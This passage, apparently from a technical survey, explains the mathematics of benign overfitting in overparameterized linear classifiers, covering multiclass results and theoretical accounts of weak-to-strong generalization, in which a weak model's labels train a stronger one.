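As the number of features here grows from a million to more than $10^{13}$, the number of aliases grows faster than the preference for the true feature. The Gaussian proof gives the same powers of $n$ but different constants. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) uses the same criterion for a signal along one direction of a more general covariance. Under this criterion, classification error goes to zero exactly when the ratio of contamination to survival does.

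Muthukumar and colleagues also simulated the ensemble with 529 examples and 12,167 features, 23 of them favored, which corresponds to $p = 3/2$ and $r = 1/2$. The SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator had nearly the same classification error at every $q$ they tried. Every training point became a support vector once $q$ reached about 0.7, although their sufficient conditions for this, $p > 2$ and $q > 3/2 - r$, both fail there. For large $n$, the sharper condition of Hsu and colleagues reduces to $q > 1-r$ in this ensemble, so the SVM and the interpolator of the labels are the same classifier wherever regression fails in the limit.

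They can agree on a classifier that performs poorly. With 1,000 examples and 70,000 equal-variance features, the SVM interpolates every training label but predicts the wrong sign for nearly half of new examples.

### Why wrong labels do little harm

Training on signs instead of scores multiplies survival by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, in the limit when the scores are Gaussian. If a fraction $\nu$ of the labels are flipped at random, the average label for a given input shrinks from $\pm1$ to $\pm(1-2\nu)$, and survival shrinks by the same factor. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the combined factor is about 0.48.

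Contamination keeps the same order of magnitude. In the example with $\mathrm{SU}/\mathrm{CN} = 8$, the ratio would fall to 3.8 if contamination stayed fixed, and the error would rise from 4 to about 8 percent. A ratio that grows without limit still does so when reduced by a constant factor, so the boundaries in Theorem 13 are the same for every $\nu$ below one half. At one half, the labels carry no information and survival is zero.

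### Why margins do not explain it

Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly are commonly thought to succeed because they separate the classes by a wide margin. Muthukumar and colleagues tested a standard margin-based bound with 32 training examples and a growing number of features. When every point is a support vector, the margin is $1/\|\alpha\|$, and the main term of the bound is $4\|\alpha\|\,\|A\|_F/n$, where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$.

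For equal-variance features, $\|\alpha\|$ is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ and $\|A\|_F$ is about $\sqrt{nd}$. The bound therefore stays near 4 at every $d$, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Adding features widens the margin, but it also increases the scale of the data, which cancels the benefit.

The margin did not predict even whether the test error would rise or fall. The paper compares equal-variance features with "weak features", each a noisy copy of the same underlying number. Margins widened and bounds stayed above 1 in both cases, but the test error rose for the equal-variance features and fell for the weak ones. The paper leaves open the possibility that some other notion of margin might work.

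### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming a single true direction still allows the signal to combine several favored features, because the coordinates can be rotated until the signal lies along one of them. The favored features have equal variance, so the rotation changes neither the covariance nor the minimum-norm solution. Theorem 13 does not cover a signal that lies partly outside the favored group.

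Muthukumar and colleagues expect the results to extend from Gaussian features to independent sub-Gaussian ones, but not to kernel methods, whose features can depend on one another in complicated ways. For evenly spaced Fourier features, they prove that classification succeeds in the first two ranges of $q$ and leave open whether it fails in the third.

The assumption of a correctly specified linear model matters more for regression. In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2023) allows an arbitrary distribution on a fixed number of important coordinates and an arbitrary relation between inputs and labels. The remaining coordinates form a high-dimensional tail, and the tails of different examples are nearly orthogonal. Shamir shows that the interpolator's important coefficients converge to those of a weighted least-squares fit, in which each example's weight is inversely proportional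 to the squared length of its tail. Fitting an example through a short tail requires larger tail coefficients, so examples with short tails have more influence on the important coefficients.

The weights can change the answer only if the true relation is nonlinear. In one of Shamir's examples, the important coordinate $x_1$ is uniform on $[-a, a]$, the label is $e^{x_1}$, and the squared length of the tail is proportional to the label. The weights then cancel the labels, and the learned coefficient converges to zero, whereas the best linear coefficient is about 1.10 for $a = 1$.

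Shamir concludes that benign overfitting should not generally occur in misspecified regression. But the example depends on tail lengths that vary with the label. If the tail is independent of everything else and all tails have nearly the same length, as with many independent Gaussian features, the weights are nearly equal and the interpolator still finds the best linear fit. Shamir's other objection applies whatever the tail lengths. Driving either squared error or absolute error to zero yields the same interpolator, but the best prediction is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error, and these differ when the noise is skewed. The interpolator therefore cannot be near-optimal for both.

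Shamir's results are much more favorable for classification. The SVM's important coefficients asymptotically minimize a weighted version of the squared hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - Y\langle x, v\rangle)^2$, where $x$ holds the important coordinates and $v$ their coefficients. Overfitting is benign whenever minimizing that loss also gives the right signs. Under mild conditions, this holds for linearly separable classes with some positive rate of flipped labels. Under a symmetry condition, it holds for any rate below one half.

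This supports the claim that classification is more forgiving, without requiring the SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator to coincide. But it does not test the middle regime of Theorem 13, because the important coefficients in Shamir's setting do not shrink to zero. The approach also needs many features; in Shamir's Gaussian illustration, it needs more than the cube of the number of examples.

### Recovering the numbers

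In the example with $\mathrm{SU} = 0.2$ and $\mathrm{CN} = 0.025$, multiplying every prediction by 5 would restore the signal and reduce the squared error from 0.64 to 0.016. But the model would no longer interpolate, because it would predict five times the correct value at every training point. Its squared training error would be 16 times that of always predicting zero.

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study this trade-off in a simplified model with one strong direction, of variance $\gamma$, and $d$ nuisance directions of variance 1. All training labels are 1, without noise, and the nuisance parts of the training vectors are exactly orthogonal. Interpolation predicts well only when $n$ is much larger than $d/\gamma$, but the best linear combination of the training vectors needs only $n$ much larger than $d/\gamma^2$. Expressed in the exponents of the bi-level ensemble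 with a single favored feature, the gap between these thresholds is exactly the regime where only classification works.

For $d = 50{,}000$, $\gamma = 100$ and 15 examples, Ranade and Sahai's formulas give a test error of 0.94 for the interpolator and 0.25 for the best combination. The best combination predicts about 26 at training points whose label is 1. They call this "benign misfitting" and show that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate can achieve it.

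Rescaling is harder if the training data contain only signs, because doubling all the true coefficients leaves every label unchanged. In *Task Shift*, LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) prove that the minimum-norm interpolator of binary labels cannot in general predict the underlying numbers. Even with full survival, the limiting error is zero only if the true score has variance $2/\pi$. At variance 1, the error is about 4 percent of the null risk.

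A few real-valued examples can supply the missing scale if the signal is sparse and the features are uncorrelated. LaBonte and colleagues keep the classifier's $t$ largest coefficients, where $t$ is the number of true features, and refit only those by least squares. With $m$ real-valued examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error is of order $t\sigma^2/m$. Without noise, $t$ such examples are enough to recover the signal exactly.

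The method can work even when the original classifier fails. With equal-variance features and one true feature, the true coefficient is about $0.8\,n/d$ and a typical false one is about $\sqrt n/d$. At $n = 2{,}500$, the true coefficient is about 40 times larger, so it is easy to find, but the false features' combined effect on a prediction can still exceed the true feature's.

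## From many classes to strong models trained by weak ones

With two classes, a classifier only needs to get the sign of its output right. With $k$ classes, it computes a score for each and picks the highest, so the true class must outscore all $k-1$ others. *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models* (Subramanian, Arya and Sahai, 2022) extends the survival and contamination analysis to this problem and lets the number of classes grow with the amount of data.

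### Fewer positive examples per class

They keep the bi-level ensemble but use $k = n^t$ classes. An example's class is the index of the largest of its first $k$ features, all of which are favored. For each class, the minimum-norm interpolator fits labels of $1 - 1/k$ on examples in the class and $-1/k$ on all others.

Learning is harder with more classes because each class has only about $n/k$ positive examples. With a million training examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the inner product of the labels with the true feature is about 1,000,000 for two classes and 10,000 for a hundred. Chance overlap with a false feature grows with the square root of the number of positives, so it falls only from 1,000 to 100. Survival therefore drops by a factor of $k$, contamination by $\sqrt k$, and their ratio by $\sqrt k$. Collecting $k$ times as many examples, with the same features and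 weights, makes up for the loss.

Where regression fails ($q+r>1$), the ratio of survival to contamination is about $n^{(1-r-t)/2}$ for contamination from the other favored features and about $n^{(p+1-2(q+r)-t)/2}$ for contamination from the unfavored ones. Subramanian and colleagues conjectured that the error tends to 0 if both exponents are positive and to 1 if either is negative. A test point is hard to classify when its two largest features nearly tie, but the typical gap between them shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\ln(nk)}$, too slowly to matter when the ratio grows like a power of $n$.

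For $p = 3/2$, $r = 1/2$ and $q = 0.6$, one of the cases worked earlier for two classes, the conjecture allows any $t$ below 0.3. With a million examples, $n^{0.3}$ is about 63 classes. The 2022 proof required $p > 2$, so it does not cover this case.

### An inequality for sparse labels

In *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, Wu and Sahai (2023) proved the whole conjecture, including the regime where regression works. They had to control expressions of the form $z^\top M y$, where $z$ lists one feature's values on the training examples and $y$ compares the labels of two classes. The standard tool, the Hanson–Wright inequality, bounds how far such an expression strays from its mean, but it does not use the fact that most entries of $y$ are zero.

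Their version assumes that the pairs $(z_i, y_i)$ are independent and centered, that $z_i$ is sub-Gaussian even given $y_i$, and that $|y_i| \le 1$ with variance at most $\pi$. For a fixed matrix $M$, typical deviations are then of order $\sqrt{\pi}\,\|M\|_F$ instead of $\|M\|_F$. Since $\pi$ is about $1/k$, the bound for an $M$ close to the identity improves from $\sqrt n$ to $\sqrt{n/k}$. In the hundred-class example, that is a drop from 1,000 to 100, while the signal is 10,000. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the earlier proof allowed deviations of order $n/\sqrt k$, or 100,000, which is ten times the signal.

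They need the inverse of $A = XX^\top$, which depends on the same features as $z$ and $y$. They handle this dependence by using the Woodbury formula, an identity for updating a matrix inverse, to separate out the few relevant directions.

When the classifier fails, it does almost as badly as random guessing. Once survival is negligible, the true class wins only if its contamination happens to be the highest of the $k$ classes, which occurs about one time in $k$.

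The result also shows a drawback of interpolation that is not visible in two-class problems. Where regression works, the condition becomes $t < \min\{1-r,\ p-1\}$. With $p = 1.2$, $q = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$, minimum-norm regression recovers the numerical value of a favored feature, yet a classifier with $n^{0.3}$ classes is almost always wrong because there are too few surplus features per example to dilute the contamination. A classifier that does not interpolate can do better.

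### Can a weak model teach a stronger one?

In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether labels from a weak model can bring out the abilities of a stronger one. The weak model stood in for humans who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a variety of tasks without seeing a true label during fine-tuning, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that it did not fully match GPT-4 trained on true labels. The method recovered most of that performance on standard language benchmarks but did poorly on chess puzzles and reward modeling, and the strong model sometimes learned to copy the weak model's mistakes.

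The experiment left open the theoretical question of why a student would end up closer to the truth than its teacher, when a sufficiently expressive student can reproduce the teacher exactly, errors included. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) proved an answer for a linear model. An OpenAI grant for research on supervising superhuman AI supported their work.

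### The subset ensemble

The true label is the sign of one favored feature. Training has three steps:

1. The weak model interpolates $n$ correctly labeled examples, using its own features.
2. It labels $m = n^u$ new examples with $+1$ or $-1$, where $u > 1$. These are the pseudolabels.
3. The strong model interpolates the pseudolabels, using its richer features.

Both models use the minimum-norm solution, and their features follow bi-level ensembles, with exponents $(p, q, r)$ for the strong model and $(p_w, q_w, r_w)$ for the weak one. The weak model's favored and unfavored features are subsets of the strong model's favored and unfavored features, respectively. The true feature is favored in both, but the weak model's scaling emphasizes it less. The strong model has every feature the weak one uses, so it can represent the weak model perfectly. Its improvement over the weak model therefore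 cannot be explained by an inability to express the weak model's errors.

Let $\kappa = q + r$ and $\kappa_w = q_w + r_w$. A larger $\kappa$ means less favoring. When the strong model is trained on $m$ clean labels, its survival is about $m/n^\kappa$ as long as $m$ is well below $n^\kappa$.

Theorem 3.3 assumes $\kappa_w > 1$, $u < \kappa$ and $u < (p + 1 + \kappa - \kappa_w)/2$, the last of these for technical reasons. The weak model's error then tends to one half while the strong student's tends to zero if

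$$p_w + 1 - 2\kappa_w < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u > \kappa_w - \min\{1-r,\ p+1-2\kappa\}.$$

If $u$ is below that threshold, the student's error tends to one half as well. Take strong exponents $(3, 0.9, 0.8)$, weak exponents $(1.6, 1.1, 0.4)$ and $u = 1.5$, so that $\kappa = 1.7$ and $\kappa_w = 1.5$:

| Requirement | Values |
|---|---|
| Valid strong ensemble, $q < p - r$ | 0.9 < 2.2 |
| Valid weak ensemble, $q_w < p_w - r_w$ | 1.1 < 1.2 |
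| Room for the subsets, $p_w \le p$ and $r_w \le r$ | 1.6 ≤ 3 and 0.4 ≤ 0.8 |
| $\kappa_w > 1$ | 1.5 > 1 |
| $1 < u < \kappa$ | 1 < 1.5 < 1.7 |
| Technical limit on $u$ | 1.5 < 2.1 |
| Weak model fails | 1.6 + 1 − 3 = −0.4 < 0 |
| Student succeeds | 1.5 > 1.5 − min{0.2, 0.6} = 1.3 |

### How nearly random labels teach the truth

The weak model's ratio of survival to contamination is $n^{(p_w+1-2\kappa_w)/2}$, or $n^{-0.2}$ here. At $n = 10{,}000$, about 45 percent of the pseudolabels are wrong, and that share approaches half as $n$ grows.

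These mistakes follow a fixed direction, spread mostly over the weak model's many unfavored features, rather than occurring independently at random. The student could learn that direction exactly, but the minimum-norm rule discourages this. From $m$ examples, the student keeps a fraction of about $m/n^\kappa = n^{-0.2}$ of the labels' component along a favored feature, but only about $m/d = n^{-1.5}$ along an unfavored one. It still fits every wrong pseudolabel on the training points, but this has little effect on its predictions elsewhere.

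The survival of the true signal in the student is therefore $n^{-0.2}\cdot n^{-0.2} = n^{-0.4}$. Most of the contamination comes from chance overlap between the pseudolabels and the $s = n^{0.8}$ favored features, which contributes $n^{-0.2}\sqrt{s/m} = n^{-0.55}$. The unfavored features add $\sqrt{m/d} = n^{-0.75}$. Survival exceeds contamination by a factor of $n^{0.15}$, so the student's error goes to zero.

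With fewer pseudolabels the balance tips the other way. At $u = 1.1$, survival is $n^{-0.8}$ and contamination is $n^{-0.75}$. Putting these powers into the earlier formula for binary error, without constants, gives:

| True labels $n$ | Wrong pseudolabels | Student's errors, $m = n^{1.5}$ | Student's errors, $m = n^{1.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45% | 8% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 48% | 4% | 35% |
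| 10,000,000,000 | 49.7% | 1% | 40% |

Even in the failing case, the student is more accurate than its teacher at these sizes, and its accuracy approaches that of random guessing very slowly. The sizes are also far from practical, since 10,000 true labels already imply a trillion strong features.

The threshold in the theorem appears to be too high. The proof computes the direction of the pseudolabels from the weak model's coefficients alone and leaves out the scale of the features they multiply. This understates the correlation between the pseudolabels and the true labels, giving $n^{-0.25}$ in this example instead of $n^{-0.2}$. With the scale included, the same argument replaces $\kappa_w$ in the threshold with $2\kappa_w - p_w$, which lowers the threshold from 1.3 to 1.2. The printed threshold does not depend on $p_w$, so the theorem would still predict that the student guesses at random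 at $u = 1.25$ if $p_w$ were raised to 2.5, even though almost every pseudolabel would then be correct. The omission does not affect the proof that the student succeeds above the printed threshold, or the existence of two phases.

Extra unlabeled data would not be enough without the pseudolabels. When $u < \kappa$, principal component analysis, which looks for high-variance directions without labels, cannot recover the favored features from the strong model's inputs. Wu and Sahai also note that the strong model can succeed with $m$ weak labels in cases where it would fail with the $n$ true labels.

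### What the proof had to add

The bi-level ensemble, the minimum-norm analysis, the two-number summary of survival and contamination, and the inequality for sparse labels all come from the group's earlier work. But the earlier proofs assumed that a single feature, or a comparison of single features, determines each label, while pseudolabels depend on a direction that mixes thousands of features.

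Wu and Sahai handle this by rotating the coordinates. The favored features all share one variance and the unfavored features share another, so the rotation can gather the mixture into three components: the true feature, everything else the weak model learned in favored directions, and everything it learned in unfavored ones. They remove these three directions from $A$, bound the error this causes, and apply the older estimates to what is left.

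The same argument extends to multilabel classification, where an example can belong to several of $k$ classes and the student must get all $k$ yes-or-no answers right to count as correct. The conditions for success are the same as for two classes. With many classes, a student trained on weak multilabels can succeed where one trained on the same number of clean single-class labels would fail. Single-class labels give each class few positive examples, which incurs the $\sqrt k$ penalty, while a multilabel gives a yes-or-no answer for every class on every example. Wu and Sahai argue for this result without a full proof, and take it as a reason to train on a teacher's scores when they are available.

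They acknowledge the model's limits. The features are Gaussian, the subset relationship is about the simplest that lets the student imitate the teacher, and weak supervision with single-class pseudolabels remains unproved. In practice the true direction rarely lines up with the covariance of the features, so they expect the error to move between two constant levels instead of from one half to zero. The link to fine-tuning holds only if the weights change so little that the network behaves like a linear model, or if one trains only a linear classifier on the network's internal activations.

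Their simulations used 50 true labels and at most about 160 pseudolabels. Student accuracy rose with $m$, but without a sharp jump. In the two settings shown in the main text, the weak features all had equal variance, a borderline case that the theorem excludes. Averaging the examples of each class, which resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, did significantly better than interpolation.

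### Rival explanations

Charikar and colleagues explain the gain through what the student fails to fit. In their regression theorem, the strong model chooses the function closest to the weak model from a convex set that contains the truth. Geometrically, the student is the projection of the teacher onto that set, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit},$$

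where the misfit is the mean squared difference between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.5 and the misfit 0.2, the student's error is at most 0.3. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely tracked the misfit.

In the subset ensemble, the strong model can match the teacher exactly, so with unlimited pseudolabels the misfit would be zero and the theorem would guarantee no gain. The gain that Wu and Sahai prove comes from having too few pseudolabels to determine the teacher, combined with features that favor the true labels.

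Hunter Lang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation of weak-to-strong generalization in classification. As Wu and Sahai describe it, the strong model treats neighboring inputs alike, which averages out the errors in their weak labels. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), this requires that the strong model be unable to fit the weak model's mistakes, but a strong model in the subset ensemble can fit all of them.

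Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion about plain fine-tuning. In their model, the strong model is a mixture of several linear "concepts", such as personas, and the weak model demonstrates the desired one with a systematic error. Fine-tuning fits the weak labels with a penalty of strength $\eta$ for moving away from the original strong model. If the squared biases of the weak and original strong models are $b_w$ and $b_s$, the expected error is at least

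$$\frac{b_w + \eta^2 b_s}{(1+\eta)^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the strong student model inherits the weak teacher's bias, while a large penalty leaves the student with its own, and no setting removes both biases. The researchers propose showing the strong model a few examples labeled by the weak model in its prompt and having it write better labels. In one test, the weak model answered a film question in the requested pirate voice but named the wrong actor. GPT-3.5, prompted with other weakly labeled examples, kept the voice and named the right actor.

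The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nothing in Somerstep and colleagues' model makes the student favor the truth over the teacher's bias, and more data only makes it reproduce that bias more accurately. In the subset ensemble, the student's features penalize most of the teacher's error. If the weak labels are noisy but unbiased, fine-tuning without a penalty is unbiased in Somerstep and colleagues' model too, though less efficient than training on true labels. The papers therefore disagree about whether the errors of real weak supervisors lie in directions that a strong model's features already penalize, and neither theory can settle that.

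### Students no stronger than their teachers

Later work has relaxed the assumption that the student has better features. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the teacher and student the same features and the same minimum-norm rule, and use real-valued pseudolabels. The student's coefficients are then the projection of the teacher's onto the span of the $m$ new inputs. Once $m$ reaches the number of features, the student's coefficients equal the teacher's. With fewer examples, the projection removes part of the teacher's coefficient vector and tends to preserve high-variance directions better than low-variance ones.

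Whether this helps depends on how quickly the variances fall. If the $i$-th variance is $i^{-\alpha}$ with $1 < \alpha \le 2$ and the teacher's labels were noisy, the student outperforms the teacher in the limit whenever $m$ is a fixed fraction of the number of features. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.41, it does so only when that fraction exceeds a critical value. With enough noise, the values of $m$ that help can form two separate ranges.

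Wu and Sahai had remarked that a strong model cannot improve by training on its own labels. That conclusion followed from their threshold but doesn't follow from the lower one. For example, with $p = 2$, $q = 1.1$ and $r = 0.5$ for both models, the corrected condition is $1.4 < u < 1.6$.

A student with more capacity can also copy its teacher if it sees too many pseudolabels. Zeinalpour and Najafi find this in a model where the student has more random features than the teacher. They cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which extra teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Wu and Sahai also expect the student to copy its teacher once $m$ is much larger than $d$, and possibly sooner if the strong features give the teacher's mistaken direction an intermediate weight.

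Oh and colleagues drop the assumption that both models are linear. Each input consists of three patches, two with signals and one with noise. The teacher is a linear network that can use "easy" signals but not "hard" ones, whose sign varies. The student is a two-layer network that can use both. Examples containing both kinds of signal matter most, because the teacher labels them correctly from the easy signal and the student can learn the hard signal from those labels.

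When data are scarce, their student fits every pseudolabel and either generalizes well or overfits harmfully, depending on the number of examples. When data are abundant, it reaches almost zero test error early in training, while its predictions still differ from many of the teacher's wrong labels. In their experiments, when training continued until the student fitted those labels too, its test error rose to about the teacher's level.
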